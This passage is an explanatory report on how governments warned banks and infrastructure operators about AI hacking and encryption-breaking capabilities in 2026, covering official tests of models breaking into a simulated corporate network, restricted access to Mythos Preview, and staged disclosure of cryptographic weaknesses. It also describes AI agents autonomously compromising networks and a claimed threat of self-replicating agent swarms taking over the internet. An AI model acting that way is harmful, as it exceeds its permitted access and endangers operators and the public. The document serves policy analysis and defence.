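# Warning critical infrastructure operators about AI capabilities: how governments decide whom to alert

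## What is a warning about AI capabilities, and who would receive it?

A warning about AI capabilities, or capability warning, is a notice that AI systems can now do something dangerous, issued before anyone knows of a specific attack or victim. Governments issue these warnings mainly to protect critical infrastructure operators, the organisations that run services whose failure would seriously harm a country. Several governments did so in 2026, as AI models became able to break into computer networks with little or no human help. Some warnings reached only a few people, as when US officials warned the heads of the largest banks in April, while others went to every business in a country.

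### Critical infrastructure and its owners

The usual US definition of critical infrastructure dates from the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's background study *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), this wording is still law and appears in later statutes and directives. The definition depends only on the consequences of a loss, so it applies regardless of an operator's size or ownership.

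The US government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* lists them as chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defense industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, healthcare and public health, information technology, nuclear power and materials, transportation, and water and wastewater. The list includes sports stadiums as well as nuclear reactors and does not rank the sectors, so deciding which operators matter most takes other criteria.

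Private companies own and operate much of this infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal efforts to reduce risk therefore often depend on whether owners are willing and able to take part. Owners may have to pay large sums up front for better security, and reporting a break-in can damage their reputation or bring legal trouble. The same study adds that an organisation outside the legal definition can still cause a widespread failure because so many systems are connected.

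Operators also differ widely in what they can do with a warning. A large bank has security staff on duty around the clock, while a small town's water utility may have a handful of employees, none hired to look after computers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, runs a project on what it calls "cyber-poor operators of life-safety critical functions". In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony to two House subcommittees on behalf of the institute's cybersecurity center, Nick Leiserson (2026) asked Congress to strengthen the country's institutions against AI-enabled attacks.

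### The bodies that issue warnings

In the United States, the coordinating body is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security. It helps civilian agencies and private operators defend themselves. Each sector also has a federal department responsible for it, called its sector risk management agency. CISA's *Section 9002(b) Report* explains that Congress wrote that role into law in the defense authorization act for 2021. Homeland Security covers chemicals, communications, dams and several other sectors. The Department of Energy covers energy and the Department of Defense covers the defense industry, according to CISA's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*. The Treasury covers financial services, according to FedVTE's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a page from a government training course. The Environmental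 Protection Agency covers water.

These arrangements were changing when the warnings of 2026 began. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended mechanisms that had let officials and companies discuss infrastructure risks in confidence since 2006, and the administration took steps to give the states more responsibility. A replacement for the mechanisms was under consideration in early 2026, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

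Two other US bodies issue warnings based on different sources of information. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates intrusions and notifies victims. According to *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Tim Starks, 2026), the FBI's September 2026 cyber strategy promised dedicated staff for industrial control systems in every field office. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects classified and military networks, and much of what it learns is secret.

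Britain concentrates more of this work in one agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and publishes advice for organisations of every size.

These warnings use the same few terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or encryption that an attacker could use, and a patch is a software change that removes it. The NCSC uses the term "zero-day" for a vulnerability that has no patch and that defenders probably do not know about. An industrial controller, or PLC, is a small computer that runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Patching one can be much harder than patching an office laptop, because the operator may have to stop the equipment first.

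### Four kinds of warning

Warnings to operators differ most usefully in what the recipient can do on the day one arrives.

- A warning of a named flaw with a patch identifies a product and a version. The recipient checks whether it runs that product and installs the update. This is the easiest kind to act on, and operators still fall behind. In its annual review of November 2026 the NCSC reported that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws for which a patch already existed. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, gives the details.
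- A warning of an attack already under way describes what intruders are doing and with which tools. The recipient can search its network for traces, disconnect affected machines and call for help. The FBI issued such an alert about Artex, software that uses AI to carry out intrusions, after both criminals and state-sponsored groups took it up. Artex was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.
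- A warning of a general capability names no flaw and no attacker. The recipient learns that break-ins have become faster, cheaper or possible for more people. It can bring forward work it had planned, such as retiring old systems or rehearsing a recovery, but there is nothing specific to look for.
- A warning of a weakness in something everyone shares concerns a common component, such as the encryption in which two AI companies reported weaknesses in December 2026. The recipient can list the places where it uses the component and prepare to replace it. It usually cannot repair the component itself.

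General capabilities and shared weaknesses are the hardest to warn about, partly because officials have no list of who is at risk. The maker of a flawed product can often identify its buyers, and investigators of a live attack can often see whom the attackers have reached. But when an AI model gets better at breaking into networks in general, everyone with a network is at risk, so officials have to choose recipients by judgment or warn the whole country.

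Western agencies gave two broad warnings in 2026, and both addressed organisations in general. In June, the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) urged organisations to strengthen their defences, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Cyber Security and AI*. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." On December 1, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

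There is often no fix to send with a warning about AI capabilities. An operator can install a patch for a software flaw within a week, but no patch will stop attackers from becoming quicker, and replacing encryption across an industry takes the cooperation of suppliers, standards bodies and customers.

Operators may also struggle to check the evidence, which is usually held by an AI company or classified. A water utility can test whether its own server has a known flaw, but it cannot test a model that the developer has not released, so it must take the claim on trust. Britain has tried to reduce this problem with a government laboratory, the AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release. In a 2026 open letter to business leaders, UK ministers said the institute gives the state an "independently verified, robust assessment of current capabilities".

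### What AI systems can do now

The AI Security Institute published its most striking result so far on the same day as the NCSC's December warning. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed against Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that the network's security design had passed a review and that its builders had not deliberately planted a way in.

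GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the cyber abilities of both Astra models.

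Progress had been quick. As recently as April, the institute reported the first model to complete an attack on a smaller, weakly defended network. In February, it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could finish with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the earlier projections.

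The Zero Energy result has limits that affect what a warning can claim. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have had the same help. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the designers intended, though it gave them no login credentials. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would escape notice in a working organisation or do lasting damage there.

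A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, tested both models against real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on "hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On easy challenges, the rate rose from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges.

From this, the NCSC judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. It also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to gain similar abilities during 2027.

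### The case that established defences still work

Many security professionals think talk of unstoppable AI hacking is wrong, and some think it does harm. Derek Johnson (2026) collected several of their arguments in September in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the recent incidents seriously but complained that people were using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" when they should be hardening systems. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, dismissed the fear that a leading model could copy itself across the internet, because such models need specialised machines found only in data centers. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, said AI companies could apply controls themselves, such as monitoring their agents and limiting the agents' permissions.

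The best support for the sceptics comes from agencies that were issuing warnings themselves. Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director at the FBI, told Starks that the measures that will stop attacks over the next 18 months are those "that would have prevented the attacks of yesterday". In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and judged that good practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. The attack tools were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

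This evidence is strong for the attacks of 2026 but weaker for those of 2027. It covers intruders who used cheap open models or illegally resold access, whereas the Zero Energy models were stronger and beat the defenses of a network that already followed much of the standard advice. Tait's argument about hardware applies to a model escaping by itself, not to a criminal who deliberately runs a smaller model.

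Opinion inside the NCSC has also been mixed on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, argued that AI helps attackers more for now because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. In its annual review, the agency nevertheless expected the lasting advantage to stay with defenders, who own their networks and can monitor and change them, but it made this conditional on investment. An operator with no one to monitor its network cannot use that advantage.

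If old defences mostly work, a capability warning needs to explain what has changed, or its recipients will reasonably conclude that nothing has. The British ministers' letter came with advice that businesses take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to the trade body techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. That advice is probably sound, but it gave a company that had ignored it before little new reason to follow it. The NCSC did better in its December warning by shortening the timetable. It asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)" and said that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

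A warning also needs detail about the threat. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might within 6 to 12 months build a network of hijacked computers capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning". Johnson reports that Martin complained that Amodei had not explained how the break-ins would work, how the hijacked network would survive or how it would evade the police. Officials could answer most of these objections without giving attackers instructions, by stating what a model did, under what conditions, and how soon others are likely to have a similar one.

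The instructions have to suit the recipient too. It is realistic to ask a bank to patch within hours, but not a utility whose pumps depend on an old controller. If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, the NCSC advises replacing it or taking it offline, and assuming until then that an intruder may already be inside.

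## What happened when the largest US banks were warned first?

In April 2026, two of the most senior US financial officials warned the heads of a few very large banks in person about the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the general public. Anthropic and the government made different choices about whom to tell first.

### Anthropic chose the makers of shared software

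Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model could also write working attacks, including one that combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

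Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, estimated in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that rivals would catch up in 6 to 18 months. Holding the model back would therefore give defenders at most that long to prepare.

Anthropic used Project Glasswing to decide which defenders got access. The launch partners were three big cloud companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (Nvidia, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

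Nearly all the launch partners make products that many other organisations run. JPMorgan was the only bank among them, and there was no power company, water utility or hospital group. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital can benefit even if nobody there has heard of Mythos. But a repair protects a customer only once the customer installs it, and it does nothing for software that an operator wrote for itself.

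Unauthorised users reached the model through an outside contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, it moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security teams apply.

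### The meeting at the Treasury

Officials knew about the model before the public did. Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department, a company official told Axios. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned technology companies about AI security, according to Torre News' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

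On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met bank chiefs at the Treasury's headquarters. Those called in included Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, though his bank already had the model through Glasswing. Regulators class all these banks as systemically important, meaning the global financial system depends on their stability. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

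Convenience also played a part. Many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, an advocacy group for the biggest lenders, when the invitations went out, according to *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Outsiders can't tell how much officials chose these banks for their importance rather than because their executives were nearby.

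The officials did not announce the meeting. After the press reported it, Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed on television that Bessent and Powell had gone through the cyber risks with the bankers "to make sure that they were aware of them". A Treasury spokesperson confirmed the meeting on April 10, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*. Three days later, in an interview for Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), Bessent called the reports "overdramatized", denied that the purpose was to sound the alarm, and said he had wanted the executives' thoughts because they happened to be in town. He also said that both the probability and the severity of cyber risk had got worse.

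These accounts agree on the facts but differ on the urgency, which a bank needs to know to decide how much to spend. Outsiders cannot settle the difference from documents, because the meeting produced "no rules, no written record, and no public statement", as Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, points out in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the bankers heard anything that Anthropic did not publish the same day. The Treasury did tell reporters that it planned further meetings with regulators and institutions, according to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*.

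### Who was not in the room

Small banks had to learn about the danger from others. Some of their leaders said they would rely on industry groups and on big banks as "canaries in the coal mine", according to ProSight's *A Call to Action with Mythos in View*. A credit official at one Midwestern bank expected small banks to respond differently because they depend more on suppliers than large banks do.

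This arrangement partly worked. By mid-May, the large banks that had Mythos were passing on what they learned to smaller banks without it, according to sources in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). FS-ISAC, a membership body through which financial firms share threat information, also issued advisories on flaws discovered by AI. But according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*, community bankers had worried about defending themselves while large banks got early access, and they welcomed a June executive order that directed agencies to help them obtain security tools.

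No comparable meeting for energy, water or health care is publicly known. Shah calls April 7 the first documented instance of the practice and expects other sectors to face it in turn. News coverage carried the warning beyond those invited. On April 15, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies in every industry to patch faster and examine their software suppliers more closely, in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The firm conceded that none of its recommendations was new.

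Anthropic had briefed CISA before the launch, but later in April the agency still did not have access to the model, according to two sources cited in Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The NSA was using it, and a Commerce Department center was reportedly testing it. CISA had by then lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, had told lawmakers that resources were "more limited than I would like". It was unclear whether the turmoil at the agency had delayed its access.

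In June a White House official called CISA's access to Mythos "imminent", according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*. About a week later CISA had the full model but no clear instructions from the White House on how to use it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). In the latest reports, from July, a CISA team was scanning federal code with Mythos and had already found many flaws. Paubox's *CISA turns to Anthropic's Mythos AI to hunt flaws in federal code* attributes this to Reuters, whose sources did not disclose how serious the flaws were.

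For roughly two months, operators were looking to CISA for guidance while the agency could not try Mythos itself. The work reported since then concerns the government's own software. It may help operators who run the same products, but CISA has not said that it is using Mythos to examine private networks.

### How regulators in other countries told their banks

Canada began much as the United States had. On April 10 officials met a standing group that includes the six largest banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the finance department and the bank regulator, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). The regulator, OSFI, warned a wider group on April 29, when it emailed the heads of technology, security and risk across the financial industry, including insurers, that models such as Mythos left less time to deal with flaws. The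 public learned of the email only because Reuters obtained a partly redacted copy through an access-to-information request. OSFI published a bulletin on AI after Reuters sent it questions, according to GDN Online.

OSFI made a sensible choice about whom to warn. A chief executive can release money, but a head of security can act on a technical warning the same day, without relying on the chief executive to remember the details.

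Britain also started with a closed group. An industry-wide financial body convened by the Bank of England met on April 22 and declared the sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The tone was sharper on May 15, when the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement to all regulated firms, large and small. The statement, published on the FCA's website, said that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do and that firms that had neglected the basics would become "progressively more exposed". However, according to a note at the end, it was not meant to introduce new expectations.

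According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board on the weaknesses Mythos had found, at the request of the Bank of England's governor. The board brings together financial authorities from many countries.

Banks in the euro area had a harder problem because they could not use the model they were being warned about. Frank Elderson, a senior supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), said in May, "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" (quoted in Free Malaysia Today, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*, 2026). In July, when the banks still had no access, the ECB issued the most demanding of these warnings, a public letter to the chief executive of every bank it supervises directly (Buch, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). The letter required each bank to submit a plan by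 October 31, with named responsibilities, resources and dates. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to the following February. It also promised to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

That letter went only to the larger banks, since national authorities supervise the smaller ones. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, issued a broader warning the same day. It called on public and private operators to review their defences, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The board had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Francesco Canepa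 of Reuters noted that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England used a softer tone that same Tuesday.

### The legal position of a company that has had a warning

A chief executive who has been warned of a danger by the Treasury Secretary cannot easily claim later not to have known about it. Shah identifies three areas of US law where this could matter after a serious breach.

The five banks at the meeting are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Under the *Caremark* decision, a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's main risks to its attention. *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about a deadly listeria outbreak at an ice cream maker, illustrates that a board must also respond once a red flag appears. Directors who persistently fail to respond can be personally liable. No court has decided whether a spoken warning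 from the Treasury Secretary and the Fed chair is such a red flag.

The April warning would probably help shareholders suing a bank's directors, but they rarely win these cases because they must show bad faith, not just poor judgment. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed claims against directors over cyberattacks on Marriott in 2021 and on SolarWinds in 2022. A bank whose board discussed the warning and approved some extra spending would be in a strong position, even if the spending proved too little.

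Disclosure to investors is a more practical worry. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires public companies to disclose material cyber risks and describe how the board oversees them. The lawyers who draft those passages need to know what the chief executive heard, and after April 7 they had no document to check. Large banks sounded calm on their earnings calls, but Alexandra Mousavizadeh of the research firm Evident said in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* that big banks were talking privately of needing a year to make the necessary updates. If a breach followed, investors would compare the banks' public and private remarks. However, Dimon did tell analysts that Mythos "does create additional vulnerabilities", and Solomon said that Goldman was "accelerating" its investment in defences, according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI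 model*.

Shah's last argument rests on *FTC v. Wyndham*, a case brought against a hotel company after hackers stole its customers' data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat unreasonably weak security as an unfair business practice, and what is reasonable depends partly on what the company knew, including from any warning it received. For banks, this is the weakest of the three arguments, because the FTC Act leaves enforcement against them to bank regulators rather than the FTC. It would apply more directly to a software supplier that had received a similar private briefing.

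Meanwhile, bank regulators were proposing a rule that would narrow what counts as an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to it in a letter to Bessent on June 3, 2026. Under the rule, examiners could step in over a cyber weakness only if it was likely to do material harm to a bank's finances. A flaw that nobody has yet exploited might not meet that test, so a bank could ignore a capability warning with less fear that its supervisor would intervene.

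Shah wants officials to give attendees of such meetings a confidential written summary. Some executives may not welcome a record that proves their bank had been warned, but it would also let a careful bank show what it had understood and done. The ECB's letter already gives euro area banks such a record.

### Whether early recipients gained an advantage

If the bankers heard only about the general danger, the meeting gave them little commercial advantage, because Anthropic described that danger publicly the same day. Access to the model was worth much more. Reuters reported that by mid-May Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had access, as did JPMorgan. Bank of New York Mellon confirmed on an earnings call that it also had access, according to S&P Global (2026). Of the five banks named as attending the meeting, only Wells Fargo is missing from these reports.

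Mythos found between several hundred and several thousand weaknesses of low to moderate severity at the banks with access, a source told Reuters, and it was especially good at combining minor weaknesses into a serious one. Those banks were fixing weaknesses in days that they might once have left for weeks. Competitors without the model had to wait for a supplier's patch or advice from a larger bank.

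The price would have kept many small banks from using Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had invited them. The model cost $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of the company's best widely available model. Expertise was also scarce. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told Reuters that his team had spent a weekend working out how to use the model before starting to look for flaws. A small bank without such a team would have got far less from the same access.

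The gap between countries is harder to defend. Large European banks have the money and staff, but they still had to rely on others. ING and UBS told investors or reporters that they were working with suppliers that had the model. Foreigners' access also depended on decisions in Washington. Security Affairs' *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* recounts that when Anthropic released a public version called Fable, the White House demanded that the company bar foreign users, and the model went offline worldwide for a time.

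A bank that finds a severe unpatched flaw in a listed company's product could also sell that company's shares before the flaw becomes public. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. The risk is small with a general warning and larger with Glasswing, whose members see specific flaws in products that many companies use. Banks routinely keep staff who know about confidential deals apart from those who trade, and they could do the same with security staff.

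### The case for and against starting with the largest banks

The main criticism of the April meeting is that it warned the banks that least needed warning. Dimon said banks as a whole were "rather well-protected". Bijan Sanii, who runs the engineering firm Inetco, told American Banker there were "hundreds of pretty significant financial institutions that are not well protected". EMARKETER's *Anthropic’s Mythos points to an urgent cyberthreat to banks* makes the same point about smaller banks, which have fewer resources to build modern defences. Warren complained that the government had "merely convened a meeting with big bank CEOs" while cutting bank examiners and CISA's staff.

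The reply is that officials have to weigh the damage from a breach as well as its likelihood. If a very large bank could not make payments, other banks and their customers would soon be short of money they were expecting, whereas a failure at one small bank would mostly hurt its own customers. The large banks also had something to learn from Mythos. Despite having some of the biggest security budgets in the country, they found more flaws than they were used to fixing at once.

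This is a good argument for telling the largest banks early but a poor one for telling only them, because damage also spreads through suppliers. A 2025 Federal Reserve staff study, quoted in Warren's letter, found that nearly all major financial institutions get many critical services from the same cloud and security companies. Glasswing covered several such companies. It is less clear who was warning the firms that run account systems and online banking for small banks. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell Bank told American Banker that the industry should focus on those firms, and that the conversations had "barely started". An attack on one of those firms could stop many small banks at once, and together those banks might matter as much as one very large bank.

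The need for secrecy does not justify warning so few banks either. Restricting access to the model made sense because an attacker could use it, but a general warning contained little that would help an attacker who had read Anthropic's announcement. The Canadian and British regulators wrote to their industries within three to six weeks, and nothing suggests that this helped attackers.

Sceptics thought the whole response was excessive. Alex Stamos of the security startup Corridor dismissed Anthropic's framing as a "marketing schtick". The security company Aisle gave the flaws Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download, and reported that the models "recovered much of the same analysis". Analysing a flaw that someone has already found is easier than discovering it, so this does not show that the cheap models matched Mythos. But if they could do even part of the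 work, withholding Mythos gained less time than Anthropic hoped, and small banks had more reason to want a warning in April. The Treasury could have held its meeting with the large banks and sent a written notice to every other bank that afternoon.

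## How was the discovery of weaknesses in encryption disclosed?

US officials had much longer to decide whom to tell about the encryption weaknesses than about Mythos. In April, Anthropic described the danger from Mythos to the public on the same day that officials warned the bank chiefs. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US government already knew, and three days earlier it had urged the owners of its most sensitive networks to hurry and had given everyone else a calmer message. Neither message named the affected algorithms.

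The advice concerned public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and lets a device check that a software update comes from its maker. Its security depends on mathematical problems that seem to require too much computation to solve. RSA, one of the oldest methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, while elliptic-curve methods rely on a different problem and need much shorter keys. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so since 2024 the US standards body NIST has been publishing replacements based on other mathematics, called post-quantum cryptography.

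### From the summer to November

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the fullest account of the private phase. From the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, about their work on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The work was progressing much faster than expected. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

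The date he gave may not be when the companies reported the weaknesses, since a company can report progress before it has found a particular flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to publish exact dates and wrote only that they made the discoveries "in recent months" and reported them promptly. The government apparently knew from the summer that such discoveries might come, but outsiders cannot tell how long it knew about the actual weaknesses before it warned anyone.

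Operators did get advice about encryption in the meantime. In June President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Around the end of September the NSA announced new measures for classified and military networks. On November 4 the NSA, CISA and Australia's cyber agency published questions that organisations could ask their suppliers.

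The NSA presented the September measures as protection against quantum computers. Nobody has yet built one large enough to break today's encryption, so the work was easy to postpone. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, acknowledged in December that some organisations might see the British deadlines as "more optional than they were intended to be". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse no longer accepted the argument that such computers "may never turn up".

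A delay of a few months matters little to a project that runs to 2030 or 2035, but it can matter a great deal to someone buying equipment. The NSA warned in December that a device's firmware signatures and hardware root of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Firmware is the device's built-in software, and the root of trust is the component from which the device starts checking everything else. A utility that ordered pump controllers in September could be stuck with the old algorithms for as long as it keeps the controllers. The November questions for suppliers would have helped a buyer who read them and took the quantum threat seriously.

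On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had made the request weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA or a similar cipher.

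VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies complied. He wrote that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports, saying it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The accounts may conflict less than they appear to. If an agency asked a laboratory to move research to a small supervised team, the laboratory might call that a pause and the agency might call it a precaution.

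### The first week of December

By late November, the rumours were partly serving as a warning, but a poor one. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published research on a different encryption problem. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries*, the attack beats existing methods only with keys much larger than those in use, and is considerably slower at current sizes.

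Anthropic had shown this work to the government and to outside cryptographers before publishing it. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the outside reviewers, the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group, noted that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. So Anthropic let anyone check its theoretical attack on the new standards but kept quiet about weaknesses in algorithms already in use.

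The disclosures about those algorithms followed over the next few days:

- On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which is part of the White House, issued a joint statement. ONCD, NSA, and CISA wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA separately published guidance for the owners of classified and military networks. It did so sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei.
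- Within hours, overnight into December 3, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the government's advice.
- Later on December 3, Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it was separate from the research Anthropic had published on Monday. Martin reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels.
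- On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they were the companies concerned. They wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", that the post-quantum standards do not share them, and that they were restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods.

Matishak and Martin wrote on December 2 that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's published research. Until Whitehouse's briefing the next day, an operator could easily have confused the two discoveries. Anthropic's paper raised long-term doubts about the new standards, while the secret findings were a reason to adopt them quickly, so a security manager who had read only about the paper might sensibly have decided to wait.

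### What officials told each audience

The NSA used its most urgent language for the networks it is responsible for protecting, telling their owners, operators and suppliers to "immediately accelerate" the switch. The three agencies told everyone else that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", but that industry and government should still upgrade "expeditiously". Britain's NCSC advised organisations to take urgent action but kept its existing timetable. The owners of classified and military networks also faced a January 1 deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

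| Audience | Message | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and suppliers of US classified and military networks | "Immediately accelerate" the switch | January 1 deadline under CNSA 2.0 |
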